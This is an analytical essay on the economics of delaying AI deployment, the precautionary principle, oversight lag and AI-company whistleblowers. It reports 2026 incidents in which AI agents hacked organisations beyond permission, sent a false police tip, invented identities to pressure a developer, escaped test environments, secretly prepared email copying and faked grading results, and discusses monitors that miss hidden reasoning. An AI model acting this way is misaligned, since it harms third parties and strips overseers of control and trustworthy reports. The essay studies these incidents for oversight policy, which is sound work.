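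Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the rate that would be best if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn of harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the technology looks worthwhile, and faster if it does not |
| Through testing or the passage of time | No change | Adopt more slowly if the technology looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

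Which row applies depends on the danger. People would probably learn about growing dependence on AI by watching society use it, but tests could show whether a model gives useful advice on biological weapons before its release, when a mistake would do far less harm. Insiders add the most when the evidence comes from tests, because they know how well the company ran those tests.

Several economics papers published in 2026 extend these models. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes, and that a company can scale up but never scale back. The regulator does not know how the company learns or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The paper proves that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by limiting how much the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the limit as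 evidence arrives. Society does no worse if the company scales up more slowly than the limit allows, perhaps because it has seen something worrying.

The guarantee depends on what the regulator knows when setting the limit. A regulator who has not heard about an alarming test result may set the limit too high. That is a reason for disclosures to reach regulators quickly, although Koh and Sanguanmoo do not model whistleblowers.

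A small trial can be a compromise between deploying and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business deciding when to install AI software, knowing it cannot recover the money it spends on installation. Rapid progress can justify postponing a full installation, because a better system will soon be available. A trial is better than waiting if the skills the business gains are worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and his model leaves out harm to anyone outside the business. His conclusion applies to dangerous AI only if the trial itself could not cause permanent harm.

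People can also use a delay to make a system safer. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a low monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay short enough that a rival does not catch up. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole task about 17 months.

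Full-speed development would take 18 months, and Gan allows for another 12 months of delay. He finds that the company could keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumes. It could do so by starting with safety research and then following the original development plan. Because the company's computing power keeps growing, development would need a smaller share of it than before, and the company could use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe would be 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

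Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. His model is more useful for showing what an argument for delay has to establish. If safety research accomplishes little and nobody learns anything, a pause only postpones the danger.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI that is far more capable than people and could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and if such AI could have saved some of them, their deaths are a permanent harm caused by delay. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

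His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. But the calculation compares launching the AI immediately with never launching it, and assumes a very large benefit. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

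The result is different when the choice is between this year and next. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Even if the AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This rough estimate counts only people alive today. So someone can accept Bostrom's concern for the dying and still support a delay, if a year of work would make the AI that much safer.

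Bostrom's more detailed models allow for delay, but usually only a short one. The optimal wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly but steadily. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

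Bostrom also finds that a plan that responds to safety tests does better than a fixed launch date. Under such a plan, the company launches early if the system keeps passing the tests and delays if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. So an insider who reports that a company has ignored its own tests is useful even on Bostrom's view, which is among the most favourable to speed.

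Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. If it matters whether future generations exist, as Parfit thought, extinction is a far greater loss than Bostrom's calculations show, and longer delays are easier to justify. Even among people alive today, Bostrom observes, the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

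The choice in the two-period example depends heavily on the benefits. If the system produced 20 units a period instead of 10, deploying it now would be worth 20 and waiting 18, even with the same danger and permanent harm. So an employee and a company's directors may agree on how likely a disaster is but disagree about whether to wait, because they expect different benefits.

Some harm can still occur while a model is held back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders get a model before its developer publishes the weights. It subtracts a yearly penalty for delay as well as the harm before and after publication. Some defenders may find a substitute while they wait, but others may have no access to a comparable model.

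Rules made during a pause can outlast their purpose. A company that has paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because it burdens newer competitors, and officials may be reluctant to dismantle a system they have spent years building. Even the possibility of a new rule can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study that found a 35 per cent fall in patents on medical implants after a potential extension of product liability law.

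How quickly a rule becomes entrenched depends on its legal form. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expect the European Union's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although it lets officials revise some provisions. By contrast, President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Scheduled reviews or expiry dates can reduce the danger of entrenchment, but they also let a company that dislikes a rule wait for it to be reviewed or expire.

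Governments cannot always avoid these problems by regulating later, when they know more. Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for strong action can weaken with time even as the evidence improves, because the action may no longer work. For example, closing borders can contain a disease when there are few cases and little is known about it, but achieves much less once it has spread widely.

### The precautionary principle

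Lawyers often make the case for early action with the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content and that scientists disagree about whether AI poses such a risk.

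The Rio wording rules out one excuse for inaction, but does not specify how much governments should spend or which measure they should choose. Stronger versions of the principle would forbid an activity until its supporters had shown it to be safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that such a principle, if applied consistently, would forbid every course of action, including precautions. With AI, for example, publishing a powerful model may help criminals, keeping it inside a few companies may concentrate power, and banning it may lead to the deaths of patients it could have helped save. Sunstein suggests that people think the principle is a clear guide because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

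Sunstein does support special measures against catastrophes, particularly when nobody can estimate their probability, as long as governments also consider the measures' costs and the new risks they create. Applying this to AI still requires judgement, because both sides can describe a terrible outcome, but the outcomes differ in size. A one-year pause might at worst lead to the deaths of people whom a year of better medicine would have saved. Extinction would kill everyone, and a permanent ban might deprive every future generation of the cures.

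A limited pause therefore needs less justification than a permanent ban, but it still has to produce information that helps the company decide whether to launch. An employee who asks for three months to finish a particular safety test can tell the company what it would learn, when it would know, and which results should stop the launch. An employee who asks the company to wait until somebody proves the system safe would find it much harder to specify these things.

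## How early a danger shows, and who sees it first

Holding a system back helps only if someone learns of the danger in time. The case for relying on insiders therefore depends on who notices a danger first and how long the news takes to reach someone who can act. During 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents reached real organisations' systems without permission, mostly during tests. The dates of these incidents can be used to measure the oversight lag.

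### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The public first heard of it on 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July.

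Three weeks before that attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) gives a figure one day higher because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

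Other companies had similar cases. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The tests in question dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed one breach on 5 August. On 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The contractor Irregular ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases. Its staff count as insiders, and they may have been better placed than any one company's employees to notice that similar breaches were happening at more than one company.

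An incident can also happen without a break-in. On 18 July, an Anthropic model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare breach. A dash means that none of the accounts above gives an answer.

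| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Company knew | Affected party told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
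| Three companies (Google) | May | – | By 18 September | – | 18 September |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |

Companies have since disclosed more cases. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes four incidents from June that OpenAI published in October. In one, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something. OpenAI did not discover three of the four until August or September. Its public list had by then grown to 19 incidents, most from May or June. On 23 October Anthropic disclosed that, during a summer test, its Mythos 5 model had invented identities to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Two days later Reuters reported that an Anthropic model had reached vote-count data behind the State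 of Georgia's paywall. That case also appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four non-profits brought against five AI developers in November.

The published cases are probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents.

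### Where the time went

Three of these cases have enough dates to show where the delay arose. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to find out and about one more day to say so.

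A whistleblower who learned of these incidents when the company did could have saved about a month in the Medicare case, nine days in Philadelphia and at most a day for Hugging Face. Most of the delay came from nobody noticing the incidents, a problem that whistleblower protection laws don't directly address. But the dates come mainly from the companies, and a company's official date of discovery may be later than when an employee first noticed something odd. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and its staff have traced the events leading to the Hugging Face attack back to May.

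OpenAI's monitors, which might have caught the Hugging Face attack in advance, were not running during the tests. Anyone on the team who knew this could also have shortened the delay by reporting it before an agent did anything wrong.

The people who receive a warning also add delays. OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach five days later, 97 days after it happened. He criticised OpenAI for the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

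Some of the delay was due to policy. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six reports. None covered the Medicare breach, which the company had known about for at least a month. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible, since a public description of an unrepaired weakness could help criminals use it, but this does not justify a delay in telling the affected organisation.

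### Whether anyone could undo the damage

Most of the damage to computer systems was reversible. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. In Australia, investigators had found no wider compromise of the network when Albanese spoke, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patients' records. The false tip in Philadelphia went into a spam folder and never reached a detective.

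Lost confidentiality is harder to restore. Agents read some of Hugging Face's internal datasets. In one of the cases OpenAI published in October, a model copied 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation's internal system. The model still had access even after its changes to the system had been reversed. According to Mills, OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users online. The company can take the images down, but it can't be sure that nobody has saved a copy.

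These incidents show a good deal about the oversight lag and very little about irreversible harm. Anthropic described the cases in its October report as having "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The Philadelphia police still called the delay unacceptable. Both can be right, because a company that takes ten weeks to notice a harmless mistake might take as long to notice a dangerous one.

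### The lag compared with technical progress and lawmaking

A delay of three months matters more when the technology changes quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At that rate, the length would grow by about 37 per cent in the 97 days between the Medicare breach and its announcement. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the doubling time was just over four months, which would make the growth about 70 per cent. Danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length, but an official who learns of an incident after three months is learning about a model that the company may already have improved on or replaced. GPT-6 Astra had already succeeded the family of models responsible for the cryptocurrency wallet case by the time OpenAI published it.

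Laws take much longer. Exactly a year passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. In that time, the length of tasks would more than triple at the slower rate and grow about sevenfold at the faster one. The European Union's AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was first proposed in April 2021. Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Even a bill introduced that January would come six months after the Medicare breach, and parliament would still have to pass it.

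A warning about a danger that is a few months away will probably be too late if it leads only to new legislation. It has a better chance if it goes to someone who already has the power to act, such as a company's board or a regulator. A warning about a danger several years away can reasonably go to a legislature.

### Two dilemmas about acting early

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that a British royal commission in the early twentieth century considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars.

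Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. This amounts to preserving option value. His advice is useful for a technology that spreads slowly but hard to follow when the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, since waiting has a downside in both. But Collingridge was mainly worried that a technology would become hard to change, while the evidence dilemma includes the danger that a badly chosen rule will also become hard to change.

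As a partial solution, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can use evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, not only from harm that has already happened. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful events after release, since even well-designed safety policies will not prevent all of them. Most of the 2026 incidents took place during testing, which suggests that the system should cover testing too.

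Sometimes one side already knows about a danger, though both dilemmas are usually described as if everyone were equally ignorant. Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare breach for the first weeks, and only better monitoring could have helped then. From 12 August at the latest, OpenAI had evidence that Australia did not have. An insider's disclosure can help when one side has evidence the other lacks, but it cannot produce evidence that does not exist.

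### What insiders can see first

The case for insiders is clearest for models that outsiders cannot use. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and that only a small number of staff used it. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, but the company never meant to release the research model itself. Customers, journalists and independent testers could have studied every OpenAI product on the market without learning that this model existed.

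Internal deployment can also hide a difference between the safeguards a company describes and those it uses. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack, OpenAI published a post about safety in models that work on long tasks. The next day, in its statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had left the safeguards described in that post switched off during the test to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is defensible if the test environment is secure. Readers of the 20 July post could not have known that the company's most persistent model had been running without those safeguards, but staff on the project could.

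Unpublished test results are another kind of early evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it reported that the model had tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of the runs that Anthropic had set up so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. Before the release, only insiders could know the figure or how artificial the conditions were. Insiders can include outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 when the model invented its false identities, months before the public heard about it.

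Insiders also see near misses, which leave little trace outside the company. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them, so nobody outside could have noticed. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that an earlier attempt to make its models safer had caused the behaviour. Aviation investigators learn much from near misses because they are far more common than crashes. An AI company that records near misses carefully gives its staff the same advantage, though staff cannot tell from a near miss how often similar attempts would succeed.

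Finally, staff can see when a company skips a procedure. They know whether anyone turned on the monitors, read the alerts or finished a test before a deadline. These facts are easier to establish than a forecast about what a model might do. On 7 July, one day before the main attack began, OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the attack. Its staff would have known why the tests had stopped and what had changed before they started again.

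### What outsiders saw first

The events of 2026 also count against the idea that insiders see danger sooner. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI's staff were nominally in charge of about a thousand agents that passed messages to one another for days, but no employee stepped in.

Outside researchers, at the AI evaluation organisation Transluce and elsewhere, searched public records of web activity and also found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports signs of agents getting round restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known. The targets included an Australian health statistics agency and, according to *Report reveals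 yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), the University of New Mexico. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable et al., 2026) reported failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. The Canadian government heard about the attempts on its archive from these researchers, four months after the first attempt.

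Once these reports appeared, others could investigate quickly. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, began investigating in late September and within days found OpenAI agents' activity on the websites of 55 organisations, including the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, notes that most of the data the agents had collected was public. Google's disclosure also came after a journalist's inquiry.

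Staff and automated checks both missed some events. In one of the OpenAI cases published in October, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. A second AI model, which marked the work, did not consistently flag the unauthorised download. In an incident on 6 October, the model doing the marking tried to upload fraudulent results itself. A company that relies on AI to check AI may have no employee able to blow the whistle, because no person has read the record.

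Still, outsiders found only traces of things that had already happened. The researchers published their findings in late September, more than six months after the earliest activity they were confident about. They could not firmly attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward. Even then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in. Outsiders see only what reaches the outside world, and they usually need an insider to explain where it came from.

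Insiders can often see the conditions for an accident before anyone else does, such as weak monitoring, an unusual model or an alarming test. There is less reason to expect them to notice the accident itself, especially when thousands of agents are working at once. This hardly matters if the harm is reversible, because a victim who notices within a week can repair the damage. But evidence about the conditions may be the only evidence that arrives in time to prevent an irreversible harm.

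### Who detects wrongdoing in other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Where someone other than the company's management revealed the fraud, employees did so in only 17 per cent of cases, though this was more often than the media or industry regulators (13 per cent each), auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent), which regulates American financial markets.

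The share of fraud cases that employees revealed also depended on incentives. They revealed 41 per cent of cases in health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. People in the other industries may have seen just as much and kept quiet. A low rate of warnings from AI companies would likewise be weak evidence that their staff had seen nothing.

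The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, reported in 2024 that tips uncovered 43 per cent of the 1,921 fraud cases its members described, about three times as many as internal audits did. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 22 per cent of the cases. The typical fraud had lasted a year before it was discovered.

In most of those frauds, the employer was the victim. A manager has every reason to investigate a report that someone is stealing from the company, but may have less reason to investigate a report that its main product is dangerous. Both studies also leave out frauds that nobody detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on companies that came under closer scrutiny because they had to find new auditors after the accounting firm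 Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

Insiders at tobacco companies were far ahead of the public. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. Six months later the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking and cancer that described smoking as a habit, not an addiction. The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. Yeaman's memo became public only in 1994, after Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. Disclosure in 1963 could have brought the official finding forward by up to 25 years.

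Exxon's knowledge of climate change is a less clear example of secret information. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023 that projections by Exxon's scientists between 1977 and 2003 were mostly accurate, predicting about 0.2 °C of warming per decade on average. The company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science for much of that time, though it denies having misled anyone. But university and government scientists were publishing equally good projections, so anyone who wanted to know about the danger could find out without an insider's help.

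An Exxon scientist who spoke up in 1985 would have shown that the company's own experts agreed with outside scientists. That would have made Exxon's public doubts about climate change much harder to believe, even if it revealed little about the climate itself. An employee at an AI company could do something similar if the company dismissed a danger as speculative after its own tests had found signs of it.

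## What insiders at AI companies have warned of, and what followed

Since 2024, a growing number of people have left AI companies to warn the public, or have done so while still working at one. They have made three kinds of claim, often in the same letter or speech. The first is factual, for example that a company's exit papers forbid criticism, which anyone with the papers can check. The second is a judgement about conduct, for example that a company is not careful enough, which depends on how much care one thinks the work requires. The third is a forecast, for example that AI will probably escape human control, which nobody can confirm until it is too late to be useful. It helps to assess these claims separately, because a speaker can be right about one and wrong about another.

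### Facts that others could check

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech's Blind Spots* (2026), would have permanently limited what he could say about his time there. He expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. Other departing staff could also lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI.

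Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported these terms in May 2024 and then published details from OpenAI's documents. Altman wrote that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. By his own account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company reprimanded him for it.

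Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

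In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied discussions of its technology. The company had told its staff and board but not the public. The hacker had not reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models, so the report confirmed a security weakness but not everything in the memo.

William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a United States Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He supplied no documents, but an auditor with the company's security records could check his claim.

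He also testified that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, as OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He judged that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He thought it plausible that someone would build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027.

Saunders added that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Outsiders usually cannot assess such a complaint, since every team wants more resources, but this one could be checked against a public promise. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it.

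In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had been raising concerns for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch misbehaviour only if the model writes down the reasoning it actually uses. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

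Korbak wrote this after OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives The Wall Street Journal's account of why. In September, an article had described GPT-6 Astra as using a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and suspected them of passing design details to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. They denied breaking any rules. Korbak said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.

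Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's reply, in which the company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The two sides disagree much less about the danger. OpenAI accepted that keeping frontier models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Researchers can also measure the problem without relying on the credibility of the people who reported it. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted acts of misbehaviour by one model but only 60 of 100 by its successor, monitoring has become less reliable.

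### Judgements about how companies behave

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six, including all four of the current OpenAI employees, remained anonymous. Saunders, one of the signatories, attached the text to his testimony. It asks companies to commit to four principles:

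1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money a person has already earned.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
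4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories made these demands because they judged that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and cannot all be relied on to share what they know. They offered little evidence of particular misconduct, although OpenAI's exit agreements, which had become public only weeks before, illustrated their point well. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

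Several people left or criticised their employers in one week of February 2026. The best known was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not identify a decision where this had happened. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained with some justification that the letter lacked specifics. Sharma had enough access to know about serious failures, but readers cannot tell from his letter whether he had seen any.

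The departures from OpenAI that week were over narrower matters. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher who resigned because she thought advertising in ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation false. These disputes have little bearing on irreversible harm because they concerned advertising and a product feature, which a company can withdraw.

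David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI in October 2026 was more detailed. He had spent three and a half years there, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release (Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). He was therefore well placed to compare what the company published about safety with what it did.

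In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson attacked the practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports his two main proposals: that companies should draw on the safety expertise of other industries, and that nobody should build significantly more capable systems until new science can show that models will behave safely when unobserved.

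Robinson's main evidence was already public: the Hugging Face attack and the incidents OpenAI disclosed afterwards. What he added was an explanation of them, from someone who had watched the company prepare one release after another. OpenAI answered that it was improving security in its test environments, working with more outside evaluators, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. Both accounts can be true, since a company can be improving and still not be careful enough. A month earlier Robinson himself had written that OpenAI was changing by the day but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

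Shaya Zarkesh made a different criticism of Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company's good intentions lead it astray, though he does not accuse it of bad faith. In his view, people who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have a reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, because the case for racing weakens if the rivals are trustworthy too.

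His evidence is a series of changes at Anthropic that outsiders can largely confirm. The company was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. His explanation for these changes is an interpretation, and Anthropic's leaders could reply that they had simply learned more about what was practical.

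Zarkesh is more believable because he credits the company with costly decisions, including delaying the pre-training of its next frontier model and moving many researchers to safety work. He also admits that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. His views since then may also be biased, because he spent the following months talking with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, who can have biases of their own.

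### Forecasts of catastrophe

In July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures, asked the American government to help slow the most advanced AI. The number of signatures showed that the worry extended well beyond a few people who had resigned. But a letter signed by so many people can contain very little inside information, and many of the signatories had seen no more of the newest models than any other customer.

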